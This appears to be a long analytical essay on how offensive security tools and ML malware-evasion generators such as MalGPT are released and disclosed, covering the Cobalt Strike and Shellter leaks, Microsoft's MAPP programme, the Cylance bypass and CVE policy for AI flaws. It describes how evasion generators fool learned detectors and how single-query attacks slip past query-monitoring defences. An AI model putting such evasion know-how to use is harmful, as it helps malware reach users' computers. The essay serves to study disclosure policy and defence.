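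Supporters of restriction answered by comparing attack tools to medicines. Anyone can buy some drugs over the counter, while others require a prescription. daniel-infosec thought tools could work the same way, with the riskier ones going to people who had shown skill and good character. Critics called this gatekeeping. He agreed, but thought some gatekeeping was necessary in a field where mistakes can do serious damage.

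Miessler suggested that releasing an attack tool helps if the people it is used against can learn from it and improve their defences. If they have no security staff, or if the tool is so good that no defence works, he thought the release only adds victims. He leaned towards releasing more tools but thought Bejtlich had a point about how few organisations could respond. A 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner, quoted in the debate, found that 35% of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer had no security staff.

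That figure matters less for tools that evade malware detectors, because a small firm with no security staff can still benefit if its antivirus vendor studies the published tool and updates the product. Miessler's test is then whether the vendor can learn enough from the release, quickly enough, to stop criminals' attacks with the tool.

### Which tools turn up in malware

Almost none of this argument rested on data. Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security firm Intezer, tried to supply some at the Virus Bulletin conference in autumn 2020. Litvak's *The OST map* (OST stands for offensive security tool) describes the method. He compiled leading open-source projects, each with many different settings, to collect the patterns that their code might leave in a finished program, then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers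 offer their insights* (2020) puts the number of projects checked for reuse at 80. For another 29 tools, written as scripts, Litvak relied on existing reports from security companies. These figures add up to 109, but ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a total of 129.

He found reuse at every level, from petty criminals to state-backed groups, but some kinds of tool were far more popular than others.

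| Kind of tool | Reuse by attackers |
|---|---|
| Libraries for running code in another program's memory | Among the two most reused kinds |
| Remote access tools | Among the two most reused kinds, led by Empire, PowerSploit and Quasar |
| Tools for moving from one computer to the next | Common, mostly Mimikatz |
| Tools for getting past a Windows permission check | Common, though some Asian groups preferred an older one |
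| Tools for stealing stored credentials | Unpopular |
| Tools that take deep understanding to use | Rare, even when powerful |

Underground forums already offered better credential stealers, so the free ones saved criminals little and did badly. A free evasion generator should likewise add less where criminals can already get something better.

Complexity also seems to have deterred attackers. Litvak advised researchers to make their tools harder to use, or at least to leave unusual values in the code so that defenders could recognise it. If he was right, research code that only specialists can run is less dangerous than a finished product with the same abilities. But his data are from 2020, and Fussell argues that AI models help people overcome this sort of difficulty.

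The study shows that attackers use free tools, but it cannot show how many attacks would have failed without them, because nobody knows what the attackers would have written or bought instead. The method also works best on groups that security companies have already studied, and on code that attackers have not changed much. Intezer (2020) found that mentions of open-source attack tools in security companies' reports had risen steadily since 2015, though some of that rise may come from companies getting better at recognising the tools.

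Litvak did not think he had settled the argument, and told The Daily Swig that there was still no hard data on the benefits of free tools. But he doubted the value of remote access tools and command-and-control programs, which give an intruder everything needed for the next break-in. He also found that free tools can help defenders in a way neither side had emphasized. Reused code is hard to disguise, so a defender who knows a public library can search for malware that contains it. In June 2020 Intezer used this approach to find many of the Lazarus hacking group's tools, which almost no antivirus products were detecting.

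Academic work has added little since. Happe and Cito knew of no academic research on the ethics of open-source tools for testing security. They cite a survey by Silic in which practitioners agreed that such tools do both good and harm, which leaves open whether the good outweighs the harm. Their own study is narrower, covering 16 papers that describe 15 prototypes that use large language models to carry out attacks. Ten of the 15 prototypes had public code, and the papers mentioned ethics for 13. The most common justification, given for 60% of them, was that defenders must prepare.

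Only three of the papers offered defenders advice on detecting such attacks or had the prototype suggest repairs, which is roughly what Bejtlich had asked every toolmaker to do. Happe and Cito also found that one paper was inconsistent about its tool. In its results, the tool fully succeeded in five of ten test networks and partly succeeded in nine, but its ethics section described the possible harm as limited because the tool had few abilities. The same paper temporarily withheld its code because disclosure was still under way. Happe and Cito wondered who was supposed to receive the disclosure, since the networks were artificial.

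One recommendation is that researchers report any specific flaw they find to the vendor, and treat the general tool as the security industry treats its other tools, which usually means publishing it. This rule is clear for a program that finds flaws in other people's software, but less clear for an evasion generator, because its successes are evidence of a weakness in somebody's detector.

### GitHub's rules on exploits

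Most researchers who publish a tool openly put it on GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. In March 2021 GitHub removed a researcher's demonstration exploit for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. Microsoft had already issued patches, but attackers were breaking into unpatched servers around the world. Many researchers objected, and some suspected GitHub of protecting its owner.

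GitHub rewrote its rules that June after asking for comments. The new rules expressly allow tools with both good and bad uses, as well as research on security flaws, malware and exploits. They forbid using the site itself to support an ongoing attack, for instance by delivering malware from it. If abuse of published code becomes very widespread, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring visitors to log in and only as a last resort by deleting it. The owner can appeal.

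These rules cover how people use the site and ignore how powerful the tool is. An evasion generator could stay up for years under them, as long as nobody ran an attack from the page. Requiring a login doesn't vet users either, because anyone can open an account.

### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike has the longest record of any vetted tool. Criminals stole older versions, removed the licence checks and passed the copies around. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware families that used cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Hospitals had to cancel procedures and delay chemotherapy. Intruders acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran also used cracked copies. Hackers tried to infect about 1.5 million devices with cracked copies over two years, according to a separate count from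 Microsoft.

On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York gave Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, permission to disrupt the servers behind the cracked copies. The order allowed them to notify internet providers and national response teams, which helped take the servers offline. Their case included copyright claims because the criminals had altered and copied Fortra's and Microsoft's code. In TechTarget's *Microsoft Fortra get court order to disrupt Cobalt Strike* (2023), Amy Hogan-Burney of Microsoft predicted that the criminals would move to new hosts and said the company would seek a permanent injunction.

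Fortra reported that by March 2025 the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had seized more than 200 internet domains, and on average they got newly found copies taken down within a week in the United States and within two weeks worldwide. In July 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency led an international operation that reported 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and the providers shut down 593 of them.

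The 80% figure comes from the owner, Fortra, and covers copies that Fortra could observe. It does not measure how many attacks the campaign prevented. Sharma (2024), in *Weaponized pen testers are becoming a new hacker staple*, cites research by the security company Elastic that attributed almost half of all malware activity in 2024, well over a year after the court order, to Cobalt Strike and Metasploit together. Some attackers may have changed tools. BI.ZONE's *Hackers favor uncommon pentest tools over malware* (2024) describes a shift from popular testing tools to less familiar ones such as Havoc, which security products are worse at spotting. Havoc is free, so there is no licence to enforce.

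Still, the campaign did reduce the supply of a leaked tool, which many people in the 2019 dispute would have thought impossible. It took an owner with legal rights in the code, a very large partner, police in several countries and two years of work. It also worked because a criminal using Cobalt Strike needs a server to direct the infected computers, and investigators can find that server and have it shut down. An evasion generator that only rewrites files can run on a laptop with no connection, so once a copy is circulating, there is far less that its owner can get shut down.

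### The leaked copy of Shellter Elite

Shellter is much closer to an evasion generator. Red teams use it to get their software past a client's antivirus product. Its maker, the Shellter Project, sells the advanced versions only to firms that pass its checks. The company released Shellter Elite 11.0 on 16 April 2025, and by the end of the month criminals were using it to disguise programs that steal passwords and other data. Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* made the abuse public in early July.

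SecurityWeek's *Legitimate Shellter Pen-Testing Tool Used in Malware Attacks* reports that Elastic traced the source through licence dates left in the disguised files, which suggested that all the criminals were using a single copy. The Shellter Project confirmed that a recent customer had leaked it. The Hacker News (2025) adds that a seller had offered version 11 on a cybercrime forum in mid-May, and that some of the criminals reached their victims through YouTube videos promising cheats for the game *Fortnite*.

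By the company's account its checks had prevented any such leak since February 2023, so they worked for a little over two years. Then one customer out of the whole list was enough. A simple calculation shows why that is hard to avoid. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance of leaking the product in a given year, independently of the others. With n customers,

chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

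If each customer independently posed a 1% risk, the chance of at least one incident would be about 10% with 10 customers, 63% with 100, and more than 99% with 500. The 1% is invented, and real customers differ, but whatever the exact figure, vetting lowers the risk from each buyer and the overall risk still rises with each sale.

After the leak, the Shellter Project called Elastic "reckless and unprofessional" for publishing without warning it, and accused Elastic of having known about the leak for several months. Shellter said it had nearly sent the leaking customer its next version, which was better at evading detection, including by Elastic, and that only an unrelated delay had prevented this. Shellter identified the customer after Elastic published its report and gave it samples.

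Elastic replied that it had first noticed suspicious activity on 18 June and had published within two weeks of determining that Shellter was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *Popular industry security tool repurposed by cybercriminals to deploy infostealer malware* dates the report to 3 July, which fits that account. "Several months" was an exaggeration, since the abuse had begun only about ten weeks before the report. In a follow-up on 10 July, the Shellter Project no longer objected to the publication itself but still complained that Elastic "could have informed us earlier".

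An earlier warning could have let the Shellter Project cut off the customer and keep the next version safe. But the company could not have recalled the copy that criminals already had, and the people at risk were computer users whom Elastic and its competitors were trying to protect. Elastic released its report with a program that other defenders could use immediately to unpack the disguised files. If Elastic had warned the Shellter Project privately and delayed publication, those defenders would have had to wait.

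Tom's Hardware asked whether the Shellter Project should have told defenders about its methods. An evasion product is worth buying because detectors miss what it produces, so its maker is under commercial pressure to keep quiet about the detector weaknesses that a coordinated disclosure would report.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Restricted release can also fail when the product is information and every recipient is a security company. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security software makers details of flaws before Microsoft's monthly update, so that their antivirus and network products can block attacks sooner. Microsoft chooses the members. A researcher who found a new way to evade detectors would have to tell the same sort of companies.

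In 2025 some of that information may have leaked. TMCnet's *Microsoft Probes Potential MAPP Leak Following SharePoint Breaches* reports that MAPP members began receiving details of serious flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on 24 June. According to ProPublica, Microsoft's own analysis found Chinese hackers exploiting SharePoint weaknesses by 7 July. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July, but the hackers got round it and the company had to issue another. Later that month, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the information had leaked through MAPP.

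The timing suggests that the programme may have leaked. There was no patch yet, so the hackers could not have worked out the flaws by comparing patched and unpatched software, as attackers often do, though they might have found them on their own. The programme had also leaked before. In its *MAPP Update* (2012), Microsoft named a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, after investigating an earlier disclosure of confidential data.

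In July 2025, Microsoft cut back MAPP access for members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, which would include China, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, thought this appeared to confirm that Beijing was passing MAPP information to its hackers. The change alone is weaker evidence than that, because Microsoft had reason to tighten the rules even if it had found no leak. A member who obeys such a law gives the information to the government without breaking any promise of its own.

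Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, reports that Microsoft now sends affected members a general written description of each flaw instead of working demonstration code. This leaves hackers less to copy, but it also leaves honest antivirus companies less to test their products against. The warnings were meant to help those companies protect their customers sooner.

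## What the single-query generator paper published

MalGPT reached the public as an ordinary conference paper, whereas Fortra, the Shellter Project and Microsoft all tried to choose who received their tools or warnings. Hu and colleagues published it at the IEEE International Conference on Intelligence and Security Informatics, held on 2 and 3 November 2021. Hu and Chen worked at the University of Arizona, and Ebrahimi at the University of South Florida.

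Their stated purpose was defensive. They argued that defenders need to produce evasive malware themselves to make learned detectors more resistant to it. They thought most existing generators simulated real attackers poorly, because the generators needed many queries and real detectors limit how many a user can make. A generator that succeeded with one query would let security researchers rehearse realistic attacks on a large scale.

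Three programmes of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for the work. One funds scholarships for cybersecurity students. Ober (2019), in *UArizona Researchers Go on Offense, Defense in Battle Against Hackers*, describes grants to Chen under the other two: nearly $1 million to protect scientific instruments from attack, and $500,000 to study hacker markets in Russia and China. Chen's project summary in *Cybersecurity Big Data Research for Hacker Community* gives the hacker project the same award number that appears in the MalGPT paper.

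Neither account mentions evasion generators. But a month before the conference, *Building the UA/Eller/MIS AZSecure Cybersecurity Analytics Program* (Chen, 2021) listed generating evasive malware as one of four areas of the group's NSF-funded security research. The existence of this work was therefore public, but none of these descriptions shows that the funder considered how a finished generator should be released.

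### The test against MalConv

Hu and colleagues took malware from VirusTotal in eight categories, including ransomware, spyware and viruses. They targeted MalConv, an open-source detector that reads a program's raw bytes instead of a prepared list of features. After consulting two malware analysts, they chose it because malware researchers use it widely. They tested it in the black-box setting, and the attacker could not see MalConv's scores.

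The paper gives the number of samples as 6,307 in some places and 6,037 in others. The eight categories add up to 6,307, and their evasion rates combine to give the reported overall rate only with that total, so 6,037 is almost certainly an error.

MalGPT's evasion rate was 24.51%, or about 1,546 files. The method that came second overall reached 15.86%, about 1,000 files, and the other three scored between 1.27% and 4.12%. MalGPT had the highest rate in every category except backdoors, which give an intruder a hidden way into a computer. Its rate there was 18.86%, compared with 21.98% for the method that came second overall.

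The single-query rule put some competing generators at a disadvantage. MalRNN, an earlier generator from the same group, scored only 4.12%, but Ebrahimi, Zhang and colleagues designed it for an attacker who could query the detector without limit (*Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors*, 2020). Its low score is weak evidence of how it would perform against a detector that allows repeated attempts.

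An evasion rate can also look high because the detector was already missing many of the files before they were altered, as happened in Košťál and Jureček's collection. Hu and colleagues do not report how many unaltered files MalConv missed, but the weakest method in the comparison scored 1.27%, which suggests that MalConv missed very few. Most of the 24.51% is probably due to MalGPT's changes to the files.

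### What a defender loses when there is only one query

Defenders can look for the repeated submissions a generator makes when it learns from a detector's output. Rashid and Such (2023) built *MalProtect*, a program that sits in front of a learned detector and records what users submit. It gives each new submission several scores, including one for similarity to earlier submissions, and a further model combines the scores to detect whether an attack is under way. MalProtect pools submissions from all users because an attacker can open several accounts. In tests with Android and Windows malware, it cut the evasion rate of query-based attacks by more than 80%.

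*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that defences of this kind depend on the attacker having to send many similar queries. If the first file passes, the defender has no earlier attempts to compare it with, and a limit on queries has no effect. Rashid and Such acknowledge that some attackers aim to use as few queries as possible, but concentrate on the more general case.

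The defender still has the detector itself, and MalConv stopped about three-quarters of the samples at the first attempt. Suppose ten different altered files reach one company, and each independently has a 24.51% chance of passing. Then

chance that at least one passes = 1 − 0.7549¹⁰ ≈ 94%

On average, though, the detector would catch seven or eight of the ten, which should alert any security staff the company has. A single-query generator hides preparation for an attack much better than it hides a large attack in progress.

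### From one research model to a commercial product

MalConv on its own would make a poor antivirus product. *Bytes to Threats* (2026), which still uses it as a baseline, found that it wrongly flagged 3.56% of harmless files, about 36 times the 0.1% ceiling that Joyce and colleagues give for many detection tasks. Hu and colleagues do not state MalConv's threshold or false positive rate in their test. If they had raised the threshold until false alarms were rare enough for ordinary customers, MalConv would have missed more malware, and MalGPT's evasion rate would probably have been higher.

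Other differences suggest the opposite. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes how commercial antivirus products usually work, as far as outsiders can infer. A product first compares a file with known signatures. A learned detector then examines the file without running it. If the result is still uncertain, the product runs the file in an isolated environment and monitors what it does. Microsoft lists 16 detection engines for its Defender antivirus, eight on the customer's computer and eight in the cloud.

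MalConv resembles one component of the second stage. An altered file that still works will behave like malware when it runs, so a later stage may catch it. MalGPT's evasion rate against a complete product could therefore be far below 24.51%, but Hu and colleagues did not test it against one.

Layers don't guarantee safety either. Ponte and colleagues had to build their own layered system, because vendors keep theirs secret, and they found that attackers who knew more about it evaded it more successfully. Filtering out more files at the early stages saved computing time but made the system easier to evade. The MalGPT result is also five years old. Single-query evasion worked against a respected research model in 2021, which is a good reason to test current products but not a reliable basis for estimating how they would perform.

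### Description, code and trained generator

The MalGPT paper has no ethics section. Hu and colleagues do not say whether they told anyone about the result before publishing it or whether their code is available. They may have taken precautions that they left out of the six-page paper.

The researchers used VirusTotal to check that the altered files still worked, so some antivirus vendors may have seen these samples. That would not amount to a report, because a vendor also needs to know where a file came from and what it demonstrates.

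Publishing an evasion generator can mean releasing a description, the code, or a trained generator. A description explains the idea and the results, but anyone who wants the generator has to build it. Code saves them the programming. A trained generator is ready to use and needs only malware as input.

| Level of publication | What the recipient must still do | MalGPT (2021) | MalRNN (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
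| Description | Write the program, gather data, train the generator | Published | Published |
| Code | Gather data, train the generator | No public release known | Published, with the dataset |
| Trained generator | Supply malware | No public release known | Not mentioned |

As far as is publicly known, MalGPT stopped at the first level. Saqib, Fung and colleagues, in *MalGPT*, used the same name for an unrelated program that explains malware to human analysts, so anyone who checks may confuse the two.

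The same group had released more with its earlier paper, MalRNN. Ebrahimi and colleagues put their code and data online so that other researchers could reproduce the work. Hu, Ebrahimi and Chen all worked on that paper, so they knew how to announce a release, but they did not announce one for MalGPT. They have not said why. They may have decided that a single-query generator was too risky to share, or they may have run short of space or time.

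Each level removes work for both defenders and attackers. Vendors can learn from a description that a kind of weakness exists, but they can't measure their own products against it until somebody rebuilds the generator. Attackers who lack the skill to rebuild it are held back too, though if Fussell is right about AI models, lack of skill was a larger obstacle in 2021 than it is now.

### The questions a coordinator would ask

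If Hu and colleagues had taken MalGPT to a coordinator such as CERT/CC before the conference, the coordinator would first have wanted to know whose product was affected. The only product in the test was MalConv. A later paper on a possible defence, *Multi-view Representation Learning from Malware to Defend Against Adversarial Variants* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022), names the Laboratory for Physical Sciences, a US research laboratory, as MalConv's owner, so the coordinator could have written to the laboratory. But the MalGPT paper presents its result as a concern for all detectors built on deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), and names no company whose product uses one.

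Hu and colleagues say that evasive samples can strengthen a detector, but in the MalGPT paper they did not retrain MalConv on their own samples or test any other defence. The one extension they proposed was meant to make evasion more effective.

The 2022 paper presents ARMD, a detector based on MalConv that examines two representations of each file instead of one. In the researchers' tests, another of the group's generators evaded MalConv 73.84% of the time and ARMD 10.30% of the time. The researchers advised developers of malware detectors to adopt the same approach. They did not report testing ARMD against MalGPT, so this work does not show how much of the original problem ARMD would solve.

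ARMD also seems to raise more false alarms than MalConv. The 2022 paper does not give false positive rates, but its figures for accuracy, precision (the share of flagged files that really are malicious) and detection rate imply that about 66% of the test files were malicious and that the false positive rate was roughly 1.8% for MalConv and 6.4% for ARMD. The choice of threshold may explain part of the increase, since ARMD also detected 98.89% of ordinary malware, compared with 82.75% for MalConv. Either way, a vendor would need to do a good deal of work before shipping such a detector.

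A coordinator would then ask when the fix would be ready in order to set an embargo. The MalGPT paper gives no date. The ARMD paper appeared in October 2022, about 11 months after the conference, and described a research prototype. CERT/CC's 45-day and Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadlines would both have passed long before then.

The coordinator would need to know who was exposed to judge the risk of publishing in the meantime. Hu and colleagues don't name anyone who relied on MalConv for protection. In 2022 they called it representative of most open-source detectors that use deep learning, but that excludes the commercial products that protect most computers. Publication endangered hardly anyone if no product shared the weakness, but if several did, their customers were exposed from the day the paper appeared. The paper doesn't mention any warning to vendors.

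Hu and colleagues say they built MalGPT to let security researchers rehearse attacks, but a researcher who has only the paper must first rebuild the generator. One who wants to retrain a detector may need only a set of altered samples. The paper offers neither the generator nor the samples, and gives no procedure for requesting them. By publishing only a description, Hu and colleagues kept a working tool from criminals, but also from the defenders it was built for.

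## Whom to notify about a weakness shared by many detectors

A coordinator could have written to MalConv's owner about MalGPT. But Hu and colleagues thought the weakness extended to deep learning in general, and no person or organization is responsible for the whole field.

If a weakness lies in one product, the vendor can repair it. If it lies in a trained model that many products contain, the model's owner can change the original but may not know who has copies. If it comes from a common way of building detectors, that method may have no owner. Researchers often cannot tell at first which kind of weakness they have found, because evading one detector does not show whether a generator will evade others.

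### Two products with known vendors

On 18 July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past Cylance, an antivirus product that BlackBerry owned. Cylance's detector was a neural network, and 84% of the known malicious files that Skylight altered passed as harmless. Loeb (2019) reports in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight had not told Cylance beforehand, and calls this "completely irresponsible". The vendor's statement in CERT/CC's *Cylance Affected* (2019) confirms that Cylance learned of the problem on the day of publication.

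BlackBerry Cylance (2019) acknowledged the problem and promised customers an automatic fix. By 21 July it had corrected the scoring on its own servers, and it said that new software for customers' computers would follow within days. It disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as universal, saying that the method defeated one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. In its internal tests, the method succeeded 50% of the time.

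Coordinated disclosure would have suited this case well. Skylight knew which vendor to notify, and the vendor could confirm the result and send customers an update without waiting for them to act. An embargo of a week or two would probably have given the vendor enough time for the first repair.

Cylance told CERT/CC that it had "fully remediated" the problem. In its note on the bypass (VU#489481, 1 August 2019), CERT/CC accepted that the patch should stop Skylight's particular attack and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought attackers could almost certainly still fool the model, and advised customers to add other layers of protection. CISA passed on the warning the next day in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

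CERT/CC also expected that Skylight's method for finding the weakness would work on other security products that use machine learning. Skylight had not tested any before publishing. Loeb thought rival products might be safer because they relied less on AI, but nobody had checked. CERT/CC listed only Cylance as affected and gave the makers of other products general advice. So although Cylance was the obvious vendor to notify, it was unclear who else should have been told.

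The Cylance note lists no CVE number. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list, managed by MITRE, that gives each known vulnerability its own number. Organisations can easily overlook a weakness without one. Spring and colleagues explain that companies' scanning tools look for numbered flaws, and that when US government rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean those with a number.

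MITRE assigned a CVE number to a weakness in a learned filter from Proofpoint, an email security company. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could learn to write emails that the filter would score more favourably. The entry appeared on 30 March 2020 but links to slides from a 2019 conference, so the finding was probably public months earlier.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) does not mention whether the researchers had warned the company. Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The engine was used only to score spam, not to detect malware, the company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that the method did not affect. Proofpoint still listed every version of the product as affected and recommended a change of settings.

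The Proofpoint entry was the first CVE number for a problem caused by a machine-learning model, according to Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. They found it hard to judge how serious both cases were because there was so little precedent. Still, the outcome looks odd, because a spam-filter weakness that the vendor rated as minor received a number, while a bypass that let through most of the malware tested did not.

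In both cases the researchers could at least identify the company responsible. The same was true of a weakness in Face ID, which Apple fixed by improving the machine-learning models, and of research on Gmail's defences, where the researchers could contact Google.

### One model in many products

A vendor that licenses its detector to 20 other security companies knows who these customers are, so it can retrain the detector, send out the new version and warn all 20 in confidence. This takes more work than for one product, but the process is the same. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a catalogue page on recognition systems that altered inputs can fool, lists a similar case from 2023. Several Cisco products shared a weakness in Snort, Cisco's engine for inspecting network traffic, and one CVE number covered them all.

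Products that use free models are harder to trace. Spring and colleagues discuss a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid the wearer from two widely used image-recognition models. One of the models had been available for download since 2016. Other programmers had rebuilt the second in several frameworks, and anyone could have adapted either for a product. The original developers could publish a better model, but there is no list of the products that contain the old one or a derivative.

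The software industry has the same difficulty with shared code and usually handles it with a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. Vendors could list their models too, but Spring and colleagues expect some to object that the choice of algorithm is a trade secret. Antivirus vendors have another reason to refuse, because an attacker who knows which model a product contains can practise evading it on a copy.

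Giving models CVE numbers could also lead some researchers to stop releasing trained models, which others use to test defences, if they come to see a number as a criticism of their work. But a warning about a specific model can give more useful advice than a warning about machine learning in general. For the T-shirt, for example, Spring and colleagues suggest infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one.

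### A training method with no owner

On 19 March 2020 CERT/CC published a note, VU#425163, about an entire training method, gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence what such a network examines can make it give a wrong answer. An attack could take anywhere from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. CERT/CC's examples were speech recognition, face recognition and a Tesla that wrongly changed lanes.

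The note defines the weakness formally. For a trained network f and an input x that it labels y, an attacker can find an altered input x′ such that

the difference between x and x′ is less than ε, and f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ y

Here ε is a small limit on how much the input may change, and y′ is the wrong label. This definition suits photographs better than programs. Spring and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the Cylance note, point out that researchers favour small changes partly because they are easy to analyse. Someone who can alter a file can usually alter as much of it as they like. For malware, the real limit is that the altered file must still work. CERT/CC said in the Cylance note that it knew of no public evidence on how much this hinders attackers.

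Nobody received advance notice. CERT/CC wrote that the note was generic, "so no vendors have been notified or listed here". It could not have made a complete list anyway, because vendors tend not to disclose which algorithms they use. There was also little to keep secret, since academics had published on the problem for years. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended layered defences and adversarial training, which makes attacks harder without ruling them out.

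Even a note this broad covers only neural networks trained by gradient descent, which include MalConv and probably Cylance's model. The EMBER models consist of decision trees, so the note does not cover them, although generators evade them too. A coordinator who wanted to warn everyone with a learned detector would need a still more general notice, which would contain even less that any one vendor could act on.

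### Numbers, scores and deadlines

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, by Spring and colleagues, is a thought experiment about what would happen if weaknesses like the one in VU#425163 received CVE numbers. The first question was how many numbers to assign. Under the rules of the time, a shared method got a single number if nobody could use it securely, but if a secure way existed, each faulty product got its own. For instance, programmers can handle the rounding errors in computer arithmetic safely, so a program that handles them badly would get its own number. Nobody knew how to train a secure network by gradient descent, which suggested one number for the whole method.

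When a single vulnerability number covers every affected system, it is normally also clear who must act. If a communications standard has a flaw, the organisation that maintains it is responsible for changing it. MD5, the broken fingerprinting method, also had such an organisation. Gradient descent, however, has many variants and no maintainer. The closest thing to a vendor would be the people who wrote the early papers, and Spring and colleagues thought it made little sense to hold them responsible for maintenance.

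Spring and colleagues concluded that the rules favoured assigning a CVE number, but several of CERT/CC's own analysts disagreed, because many organisations require staff to fix numbered vulnerabilities promptly and this one had no fix. These analysts preferred to treat the problem as a category of weakness, such as the one on GCVE's page, which describes a type of mistake without attributing it to a particular product. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation. The rules have changed since then, and the fourth version, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), took effect in August 2024.

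Severity scores caused more trouble. The standard system runs from 0 to 10 and assumes a reasonable worst case. For gradient descent, that might be an attacker who crashes a car by fooling its steering system over a network, without an account or any help from the user. That attack scores 10.0. A program that sorts holiday photographs would get the same score if it also used gradient descent. Spring and colleagues suspected that the scoring system was at fault. CERT/CC left the scores blank in both of its notes.

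A detector's error rates might be a better measure. Spring and colleagues suggest that a system's security policy include the rate of mistakes its owner will accept. An attacker who makes rare mistakes common then violates the policy. Suppose a vendor accepts that its detector misses 2% of malware. A generator with MalGPT's evasion rate of 24.51% would raise that rate about twelvefold. The vendor would have a measurable breach of its policy to investigate, but other vendors would learn little about their own products from the number.

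Machine-learning researchers mostly post their work on arXiv, a public site for research papers, without warning anyone who builds or uses the system concerned. Spring and colleagues call this "zero notification". By 2020 one widely followed list contained more than 1,900 papers on attacks against machine learning and defences for it. Spring and colleagues doubted that academics, who are under pressure to publish quickly, would agree to wait. They predicted a conflict with the security industry's customs but not which side would prevail.

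Academic habit only partly explains the lack of notice. An author who wanted to report a weakness in gradient descent would have had nobody to report it to, and no date by which a fix might be ready. Skylight did not have that excuse, but it gave no notice either.

### Proposals to extend the system

Cattell and colleagues propose a separate procedure, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside what a model was designed to do, which covers unfair decisions as well as security problems. The developer would publish a document stating the model's purpose and limits. Reports would go through automated checks, and an independent panel would settle disputes. A use the developer had not foreseen could come within the model's scope if it were common.

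The proposal starts from the fact that learned models always make some mistakes. One spam message in an inbox is not evidence of a wider weakness, and even thousands may only mean that the developer should add them to the training data. A report is valuable when it describes an easily repeated way around the filter. Similarly, a vendor can add a single missed malware file to its training examples, but an evasion generator shows that the vendor can expect many more missed files.

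An independent panel might have settled whether the Cylance bypass was universal and whether 84% or 50% was the fairer figure. It would have been less help with a weakness in gradient descent, because the procedure needs a model with a stated purpose and a developer responsible for it, and a training method has neither. Antivirus vendors might also resist publishing the limits of their detectors, for the same reason they hide which models they use.

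NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes its own models, argues for the opposite approach. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* holds that a CVE number should help users find and fix a specific problem. Any model can misjudge a manipulated input, so giving one model a number for this would not identify a problem specific to that model. NVIDIA would assign any such number to the application around the model, for failing to control access or detect malicious queries. Its main exception is a model that someone deliberately corrupted during training.

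This works better for a customer-service chatbot than for a malware detector. An antivirus product has to examine hostile files from strangers, so it cannot keep them away from its model. And if a generator needs only one query, there is no suspicious series of queries to notice. But if the number belongs to the application, as NVIDIA argues, then it belongs to the antivirus product, and the vendor can add a signature or another layer of detection even if the model stays weak.

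The people who run the CVE list have tended towards the same view. They formed a working group on AI in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. The group was still working out the programme's position in January 2025, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025). By October it had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers, and it told the Board that most problems arise in applications and not in the models. The draft concentrated on problems such as faults in how software loads a model file, and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text that a model reads. Neither is much like a malware detector's wrong verdict. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) studied entries from 2021 to 2025 and still considered it unclear whether the list could adequately record AI-related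 vulnerabilities.

In 2026 the CVE Program focused largely on vulnerabilities that AI finds in ordinary software. An April forecast in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) put the year's total at 70,135 new entries, up from 48,171 in 2025. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that more than 530 organisations can now assign CVE numbers, compared with about 120 in 2020. Under the program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, leading AI companies may assign numbers to some of the flaws they find in other organisations' products. They must notify the supplier before publishing. If the supplier does not assign CVE numbers itself, they can assign one after 72 hours unless someone else already has.

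That rule assumes there is a supplier. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Daniel Larson of CISA said it has become hard to route reports about abandoned projects and shared components, where nobody is clearly responsible for assigning a CVE number. A report about a way of building detectors would be even harder to route, because it would not concern an ordinary program with identifiable code.

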